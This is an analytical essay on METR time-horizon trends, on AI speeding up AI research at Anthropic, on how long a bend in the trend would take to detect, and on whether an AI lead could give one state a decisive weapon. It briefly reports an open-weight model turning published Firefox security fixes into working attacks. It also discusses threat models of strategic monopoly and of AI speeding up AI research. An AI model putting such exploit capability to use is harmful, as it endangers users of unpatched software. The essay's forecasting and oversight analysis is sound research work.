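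Progress may also slow because each improvement may take more work than the last. This could decide the outcome, because in the example of successive generations, the gaps shorten only if the speed of research grows by a larger factor than the work required. Davidson sees slight evidence that effort now yields more progress than expected, because reinforcement learning made some progress unusually easy. Such gains may not recur. New algorithms also take time to have an effect, since a company has to train a model with them first. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in August, and it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

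Weak judgment could limit the loop even if coding became instantaneous. METR's recent tests, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, suggest that this limit still applies. In July, METR (2026) modelled a researcher who divides their time between coding and other work. The researcher's speed-up is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. METR did not know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tried a range. The table uses the formula for a researcher who used to spend half their time on coding.

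| Value of σ | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (code cannot replace other work) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |

When σ is low, better coding agents soon stop helping much, and further acceleration has to come from better research judgment. When σ is high, a company can partly make up for poor judgment by testing far more ideas, but this takes more computing power. Poor judgment and scarce computing power could therefore reinforce each other as limits on progress, because agents that choose experiments badly waste computing power.

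Davidson thinks it is still uncertain whether the loop would keep accelerating AI progress. The November evidence makes full automation of AI research look closer, but provides less support for continued acceleration after that. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. A lasting increase of that size would bend the trend upward and could still leave rivals much less time to respond.

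### Does any horizon mark the start of a jump?

No particular horizon clearly marks the start. Forecasters have used one year and three years for the Automated Coder, and Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a possible point of danger. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI was already speeding up research substantially when the best measured 80% horizon was about three hours. Unreleased models probably had longer horizons, but at METR's latest doubling time, public models would not have reached a one-year horizon until 2029.

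The speed-up also came before full automation. In September, METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Anthropic's policy now includes a threshold based on the pace of research. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it might cross this threshold very soon, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an earlier warning threshold in the same area.

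A threshold based on the pace of progress is more directly related to the mechanism behind a jump than one based on horizons, but reaching it does not mean a jump has begun, because progress can double in speed and then stay at that speed. A jump requires the pace to keep rising, which depends on computing power, the supply of ideas and the quality of judgment as well as on how long agents can work. Two companies with the same agent, and so the same horizon, could get very different results if one had ten times as much computing power for experiments.

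## Would a bend in the trend be seen in time?

If AI speeds up AI research, time horizons should start doubling faster, and the line on METR's logarithmic chart would bend upward. The bend gives early warning only if analysts can distinguish it from measurement error while there is still time to act.

### How long does it take to detect a bend?

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is log₂(66/5.3) = 3.64 doublings. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error σ is 0.93 doublings. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original task suite gives almost the same σ, 0.89. METR wrote in a January 2026 note that it had "no idea" whether that model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Alexander Barry of METR thought more complex statistical models were unlikely to move the results outside the published intervals, so σ is a reasonable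 starting point.

Suppose the doubling time suddenly falls from d₁ months to d₂. After t months, the horizon is above the old trend by

t × (1/d₂ − 1/d₁)

doublings. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, the difference is t/4. It reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, after 7.4 months. The horizon has then grown 13-fold, compared with 3.6-fold on the old trend. A 12-hour horizon would have become 157 hours, almost the one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues chose as a possible point of danger. If the doubling time falls only to three months, a single measurement takes 22 months to show it.

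Several models give more information than one. Suppose a new leading model appears every month, the errors are independent, and the analyst knows both the old trend and the date of the break. The analyst measures how far each model lies above the old trend and fits a line to those distances, starting from zero at the break. After n months, the standard error of the slope is

σ/√(1² + 2² + … + n²)

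Later models give more evidence of a bend because the old and new trends have had longer to separate. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, the growth rate rises by a quarter of a doubling per month, and the estimated change in slope reaches two standard errors after five to six months. If it falls from four months to three, the growth rate rises by only a twelfth of a doubling per month, and the change takes about eleven months to detect. By then the horizon has grown about 13-fold.

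METR tests every model on the same tasks, so the errors are correlated. This can help, because a suite that is too easy raises every model's horizon by a similar factor and leaves the slope unchanged. METR's January note says that comparisons between models are therefore a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

Shared tasks can also delay detection, because the horizon estimates for the newest models all depend on the same few long tasks, which hardly affect the estimates for older models. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of late 2025, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's estimated horizon considerably. If METR's human completion times for those tasks are too long, the estimated horizons of all the new models will be too long as well, and testing more models will not remove the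 error.

An analyst who doesn't know when a break will occur, and so checks for one every month, has many chances to find one by accident. With the single-measurement test and a threshold of two standard errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 24% even if growth never changes. Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts that chance to 1.6%, but real bends then take longer to detect.

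The table shows how these complications change the answer. Each row after the second changes one assumption of the monthly slope test.

| Test | Months to detect a fall from 4 to 2 | Months to detect a fall from 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement | 7.4 | 22 |
| Monthly models, independent errors, known break date | 5 to 6 | 11 |
| Half of the error variance shared by all models | 4 | 9 |
| Half of the error variance shared by new models only | 6 | 14 |
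| Old doubling time as uncertain as METR's (107 to 161 days) | 6 | 13 |
| Threshold of three standard errors | 7 | 15 |
| 80% chance of detection | 7 | 14 |

The times in every row but the last are when the expected signal reaches the threshold, so the chance of having detected the bend by then is only about even. For an 80% chance of passing the stricter threshold, the wait is eight months for the larger change and 18 months for the smaller one.

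It was realistic to assume one newly measured model a month until spring 2026. METR's log lists horizons for ten models between 19 November 2025 and 8 May 2026, although some were not leading models. Since then, saturation of the task suite has made the errors in horizon estimates larger for the models that matter most.

### Moss's reanalysis

Growth might also speed up without a clear break. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to METR's data on models released up to December 2025. In the first, ability grows at a steady rate, so the horizon grows exponentially. The others are a quadratic that accelerates, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ.

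| Curve for ability | One-month horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | – |

For a horizon of 125 years, the gap between the dates forecast by steady growth and by the quadratic widens to more than two and a half years. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

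Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of these curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that steady growth and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, though a single smooth curve did not fit a visible kink in the data well.

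Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, fitted a line with one break to the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The break fell in early 2024, and growth was much faster afterwards. In a weighted combination of the broken line and a straight one, the broken line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". Once the analysis allowed for those errors, the evidence for a break was weak, even with well over a year of data after it.

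Moss is right that METR's data cannot settle whether growth is exponential or gradually accelerating, because the four curves give similar values for past models. This seriously limits long forecasts, but some changes would still be detectable. If the doubling time suddenly halved, new models would soon be far from the old line.

Moss also thought METR had overstated the 80% horizons about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones pull down the average success rate. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects much of this variation because METR fits it to all the tasks, and Moss admitted describing METR's method wrongly. Barry's model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The disagreement is mainly about the level of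 the trend, so it matters little for detecting a bend.

### A jump or a bend?

A one-time jump raises ability but leaves the growth rate unchanged, while a bend keeps adding to the gain. The two can look alike over a short period.

Progress seems to have both jumped and sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted later models. On METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

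The same problem affects the evidence from Anthropic. According to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), METR found that the company's version of the index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic looks for acceleration by splitting the record at a chosen model, fitting a line to each part and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

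A jump can raise this ratio without any bend. Suppose models appear evenly over a year and the true slope stays at 15 points a year. A jump of 9 to 12 points halfway through the year would raise the fitted slope to 29 points a year. The exact size needed depends on whether the two fitted lines have to meet.

In its assessment, METR rejected a jump alone as the explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview fitted quite well if the slope also rose, to 1.63 times its earlier value. The next table simplifies the three possibilities and is not fitted to the individual scores. In each case the index gains 29 points in a year, any change of slope comes in October 2025, and any jump comes in April 2026.

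| Points gained since October 2025 | Bend only | Jump only | Jump and smaller bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, before the jump | 14.5 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| April 2026, after the jump | 14.5 | 21.5 | 16.8 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| October 2027 | 58 | 44 | 53.5 |

The jump-only column differs from the bend by seven points in April, which is large enough to notice. The last column, which combines a jump with a smaller bend, differs from the bend by only about two points. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the public index is about three points either way, so the combination would be very hard to rule out with a few models. A year later, the two forecasts would still be only 4.5 points apart.

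The 4.6-point jump in the last column is plausible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd read Anthropic's index in spring 2026 as showing about six months of progress in two, which is four months ahead of trend, or five points at the old rate. Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the faster progress, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though dprkay wondered whether METR meant only the change in slope.

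dprkay's guess is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. These are informal refits of one chart with wide error bars, so they are weak evidence for that particular history. They do show that the public data leave room for it.

An analyst who wants to establish a bend while allowing for a simultaneous jump can no longer use the distance between the new models and the old trend. Only the slope among the new models counts. With n monthly models and independent errors, its standard error is

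σ × √(12/(n(n² − 1)))

In the horizon example, detecting a fall from four months to two then takes nine months instead of five or six. Detecting a fall from four months to three takes 19 months instead of 11.

### The delay before a measurement appears

These calculations assume that a model's horizon is public as soon as the model exists. In practice, the company first uses the model internally, then releases it, and METR publishes its horizon later. METR's testing takes at least a week or two, but the gap between release and publication varies by far more than that. The next table compares the dates in METR's log with the release dates in Epoch AI's data.

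| Model | Release | METR's horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

The gap can disappear when METR gets a model before release. But METR still waits for the release before publishing, so a delay remains between the start of internal use and publication. In a chart of its engineers' output, Anthropic marks internal access to Mythos Preview at an earlier date than its release.

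A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so the public record may omit the models driving the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

Suppose a company uses each model internally for one to three months before release. METR then takes up to two and a half months to publish, and an analyst needs five to nine months of models to detect a fall in the doubling time from four months to two. The total delay would be 6 to 14.5 months, during which horizons doubling every two months would grow between 8-fold and about 150-fold.

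### The faster growth of 2024

METR first saw a hint of the faster pace in March 2025, based on only six models. *METR Time Horizons* calls that estimate "pretty speculative". METR confirmed the faster pace with the new task suite in January 2026.

How long it took to detect the change depends on when it happened. Epoch AI's analysis estimates that its own index accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and that METR's horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The first suggestion of a change therefore came 5 to 11 months after it happened, and confirmation came after 15 to 21 months. At METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, horizons grew 11-fold to 30-fold between the change and its confirmation.

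This is roughly what the detection formula predicts. METR's error bars used to be about a factor of two either way, which corresponds to a standard error of half a doubling. With errors of that size and a new leading model every two months, a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 4.3 months should take eight to ten months to detect. Clearly distinguishing it from other explanations should take longer.

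The horizon trend signaled this change before Epoch AI's analysis, which includes models from December 2025. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, six months before METR's note, so people who followed the technology closely had a reason to expect faster progress before the chart could show it. The chart added an estimate of how much faster, which was uncertain for most of the following year.

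Epoch AI found no acceleration in a fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change. An official watching only that benchmark would have had no warning.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The second case is more relevant to a jump, because METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR dates the start of the faster growth to October 2025 and reported it on 5 November 2026, 13 months later.

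The horizon chart gave no clear signal in between. On the January suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's central estimate for the early Mythos Preview, which came out about four and a half months later, was 17.4 hours. That is a gain of 1.7 doublings, while the existing trend predicted about one. The extra two-thirds or so of a doubling is less than one standard error, even before allowing for an unknown break date.

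Todd had proposed checking Mythos's 80% horizon, which should be about six hours if the model was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied. That would be six months of progress in two months. METR's estimate of 3.1 hours suggested a smaller gain, but its interval extended to 6.7 hours and so did not exclude Todd's figure. Todd had already judged that there were signs of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

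In a note for METR on 8 July, Kwa argued that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the quality of the code had not changed, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Anthropic's best guess there was slightly under twofold, and it thought the true figure was probably lower, though it considered one above twofold plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report.

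METR's judgment that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold as of 15 July came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. METR began its work at Anthropic on 12 August, so most of the delay came from the investigation.

The public could perhaps have noticed the change sooner without internal data. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, but made this argument only after METR's report, and attributes the change to reinforcement learning. An official who saw a bend could not have known from it whether AI was speeding up its own development.

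So the horizon trend gave an early but tentative signal of the first case and no clear signal of the second. The best evidence of the second came from a company's own scores and from evaluators with access to them.

### How much time would be left?

The time available to respond is the time between the bend and the event people want to prepare for, minus the time it takes to detect the bend. Nobody knows how long after the bend the event would come, but current forecasts give a rough range.

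Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year of November 2026. The bend in the trend would then have come about 25 months before superintelligence. Detecting it took 13 months, which would leave 12 months of warning. In the simulations that matched Anthropic's recent progress, the AI Futures group's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027, which would leave only three months.

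A government could do some things within a few months, such as asking a company to show an evaluator its internal scores. A new law, an agency to enforce it and stronger security for AI models would take longer. If those took 18 months, the government would have had to detect the bend within seven months to be ready by the date in Cotra's extrapolation. To be ready by February 2027, it would have had to start two months before the bend.

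An official could gain time by acting on weaker evidence. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a threshold of one standard error would allow a single measurement to reveal the change after 3.7 months instead of 7.4. But with monthly checks, that threshold would produce at least one false alarm in 87% of years when the trend hadn't changed. That would be tolerable if an alarm only prompted a request for company data, but not if it halted the training of new models.

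Earlier testing would save time without adding false alarms. If METR could test models when companies began using them internally, and report the results to officials immediately, it could remove most of the one to five and a half months that now pass before a horizon becomes public. Officials would still have to wait for enough models to distinguish a bend from noise.

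## Can the trend tell a decisive weapon from a general-purpose technology?

Rapid growth in time horizons is consistent with AI becoming either a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology, so officials who detected a bend in the trend early enough to act would still have to decide which to prepare for. Deterrence and security are urgent if AI is about to give one state a decisive weapon, but training engineers and reorganising ministries will matter more if AI changes the balance of power the way electricity did.

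### Superweapons and wonder weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage that an AI-designed "superweapon" could bring. At the lower level, a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", deterrence would also fail. AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation.

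The paper's main route to a strategic monopoly is AI that does all AI research. Its hypothetical example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade's worth of AI development would take one year.

In his work at RAND, Mitre listed a "decisive wonder weapon" as the first problem that AGI poses for national security, and a broader shift in power as militaries adopt AGI at scale as the second. Adoption could change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, and whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd add that the threshold at which AI becomes AGI may be unknowable.

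### Slow diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies. In the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding says that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that adopted the newest inventions most widely, not necessarily those that monopolised them. Ding emphasises the education and training that made this adoption possible. The theory predicts that power will shift gradually, perhaps to a country that did not invent the technology. Ding rates China's ability to spread new technology well below its reputation, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*.

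In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, making useful products, and adopting those products. These happen at different speeds, and adoption can trail invention by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods rather than the usefulness of applications. A time horizon would therefore mostly measure invention.

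Narayanan and Kapoor do expect AI to matter, and write that calling it normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Their disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is about how suddenly that impact will come. Their newsletter post *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

### What each view predicts for horizons

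If automated research will lead to a decisive AI weapon, task horizons should keep growing at least until agents can do that research, and should probably grow faster afterwards. The diffusion view is compatible with any rate of horizon growth, because it holds that the slow part is adoption, which comes after invention. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a one-month horizon in 2027 and still expect armies and hospitals to take decades to change.

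An illustration with invented numbers shows how little continued growth should change anyone's mind. Suppose an analyst gives the decisive-weapon view a 20% chance of being right and the diffusion view the other 80%. Suppose too that continued exponential growth has a probability of 0.9 on the first view and 0.8 on the second. After seeing the growth, the analyst should give the decisive-weapon view a probability of

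(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.82

or about 22%. It would take twelve independent observations of this strength to bring the analyst above 50%. New models on the same trend are far from independent, since after ten doublings both camps expect an eleventh.

The next table applies the same calculation to other patterns. All the probabilities are again invented.

| Pattern | Probability if AI is heading for a decisive weapon | Probability if AI spreads slowly | A prior of 20% becomes |
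|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth continues | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Growth stalls | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11% |
| Growth speeds up for all leading developers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| One developer pulls steadily away from all others | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% |

A general speed-up is only moderate evidence of a decisive weapon, because invention can speed up while adoption stays slow. A widening gap between developers distinguishes the two views better. If a lead in AI research helps the leader extend it, the leader's horizon should double faster than its rivals'. If knowledge leaks and competitors imitate the leader, the developers' lines on a logarithmic chart should stay roughly parallel or converge.

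For example, suppose a leader's horizon is 3.2 times as long as its rival's. If the leader's horizon starts doubling every two months while the rival's doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio reaches about 20 after a year. With measurement errors as large as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, an analyst who compared one new model from each side could barely detect even this change after a year, and only if they already knew the original ratio precisely.

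### How much is a six-month lead worth?

A rise in everyone's horizon could make the world more dangerous without giving any state an advantage over the others. For an advantage, the gap between rivals matters. If the leader is L months ahead and horizons double every d months, the leader's horizon is

2^(L/d)

times as long as the follower's. A six-month lead at a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a ratio of about 3.2. At the 129 days that Metavert reports for models released since 2023, six months is worth a ratio of 2.7, or anything from 2.2 to 3.4 across the interval of 104 to 158 days.

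Current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models fall on both sides of six months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, as Chinese companies face export controls and a crackdown on training on American models' answers.

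Open-weight models, which rivals can download, have been closer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The table converts some of these lags into horizon ratios, assuming that models lag by the same amount of time in horizons as on other tests.

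| Gap | Lead | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Ratio if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Chinese models, Ahmed's upper figure | 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Leads between American companies have been of similar size and have not lasted. Since spring 2024, OpenAI has ranged from slightly ahead of the frontier trend on the Epoch index to almost six months behind it, and Google from slightly ahead to about seven months behind.

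The choice of test affects all these figures. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones, which developers can more easily train for. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American and Chinese models differed by 2.7% in performance. This gap is consistent with a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

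Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) did a similar calculation directly from METR's data. It put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, a 1.74-fold difference in horizon at the 5.5-month doubling time it found for closed models. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the same lag would mean a 2.3-fold difference. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, also found that open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. So far, the public record looks more like imitation than like one developer pulling away, though it can't rule out a larger lead in unreleased models.

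### Could a threefold ratio be decisive?

Suppose a follower's agent has a ten-hour horizon and the leader's has a 32-hour horizon. On METR's curve, with the slope from the earlier worked example, the leader's agent succeeds on 72% of ten-hour tasks and the follower's on 50%. For tasks that take people a month, the rates are about 21% for the leader's agent and 10% for the follower's.

The follower could partly compensate by trying more often. If attempts were independent and successes were easy to recognise, three attempts at a month-long task would give the follower a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, which is better than the leader's chance with a single attempt. In practice, agents fail some tasks every time, so repetition helps less than this. Still, a twofold difference in success rates on hard projects would rarely leave a well-resourced rival helpless.

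A modest ratio between the leader's and the follower's task horizons could be decisive if one critical project lay just beyond the follower's reach. The leader would then have to finish the project and use the result before the follower caught up. Faster growth in horizons raises the ratio but does not give the leader more time. If the follower stays six months behind, the leader has six months whether horizons double every seven months or every two.

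Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that six months is a long time if AI research has become ten times as fast. A leader whose research sped up that much six months before a follower's would gain five years of progress at the old pace. If horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months, that would be almost 17 doublings, or a factor of about 100,000. Nobody could measure such a horizon, but the calculation shows how the two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same six-month lead. They disagree about the research loop, and the current size of the lead does little to resolve that.

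*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) reached a similar result with an economic model of two rival blocs. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware, and in some versions capital. Across 4,000 simulations, the leader started with an initial lead of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The length of the lead made almost no difference to how often the blocs eventually converged (20 to 24% of runs), but a longer lead made the divergence more severe. When capital adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month lead and 62% of runs with a two-year lead.

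These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. More than 60% of the range for the technology gap's own growth rate assumed that a lead would reinforce itself. The more useful finding is that 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap had a self-reinforcing lead. In those runs, if the follower began a strong effort to slow the leader once the leader was five times as rich, it prevented the 100-fold gap only 12% of the time. Where the gap came from reinvestment and deployment instead, the same effort worked 93% of the time. Sytsma therefore recommends monitoring feedback, such as how quickly AI use is spreading and how much of the gain goes into new hardware, neither of which a horizon chart shows.

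### What a horizon leaves out

Two states with the same model have the same horizon, even if one can run a hundred times as many copies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect access to AI chips to become a basis of national power because chips determine how many copies a state can run. The work of searching an enemy's software for flaws can partly be divided among many agents, so a state could gain a large advantage in cyber operations just by running more of them. METR leaves this kind of divisible work out of its tasks.

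The horizon trend also leaves out defences. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. Sending updates out faster would have reduced the danger without changing any model's horizon. The same agent is also much more dangerous to some targets than to others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known flaws unfixed for years, because they cannot interrupt service or because the supplier has gone out of business.

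Wider adoption can outweigh a better model. In the earlier example, the leading country's agent succeeds on 72% of ten-hour tasks and the follower's on 50%. If organisations in the leading country give 20% of such tasks to AI and those in the other country give it 40%, AI completes 14% of these tasks in the leading country and 20% in the other. These adoption rates are invented, but they show how a country with the shorter horizon could have the advantage under Ding's theory.

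Weapons and factories also take time to build. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A six-month lead would end before the leader finished most of these, unless AI greatly shortened construction. According to Caixin Global's account of the AI Index, the United States is ahead in leading models and private investment but China is ahead in robots, so the leader in software may not lead in production.

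Finally, an opponent would respond. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and there is no reason to think China would do less. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also credit the companies' own efficiency. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state that saw a rival nearing dominance would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They think this threat could deter anyone from seeking dominance.

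These responses depend on what leaders believe about the advantage. In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who saw a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive a dangerous race. They recommend making a country's AI systems resilient enough that an attack on them would achieve little. Officials who mistook a rising horizon for a sign of an approaching decisive weapon could therefore provoke the conflict they feared.

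### A general ability to do research

A good reply to this list of omissions is that superintelligence would not have to be a weapon itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Agents that could carry out long research projects might work on submarine detection, drones, missile defence and faster manufacturing at the same time, and could also look for ways around an opponent's defences. An analyst who demanded evidence of one particular weapon might miss the more general ability that would produce it.

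The number of fields could matter a lot. Suppose a leader's agents work in 20 fields, each with a 5% chance of producing something decisive. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one success is 64%. If all the fields depend on the same uncertain factor, such as whether AI can do good research without years of physical experiments, the probability could be as low as 5%.

This reply gives people a reason to care about long horizons even if they doubt that any specific superweapon is close. It applies best to cyber operations, where the product is software that a state can copy and use at once. It is weaker for submarine detection, because the leader would have to test new sensors at sea and install enough of them to find every submarine before the other side changed its tactics.

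A decisive capability also requires research ability that goes well beyond METR's tasks, and a lead that lasts through testing and production. Software horizons give some reason to expect the broader research ability, but no information about whether a lead would last. Evaluators could test research ability more directly by giving rival developers' models the same month-long projects in several militarily important fields, including projects where the next step depends on the result of a physical experiment.
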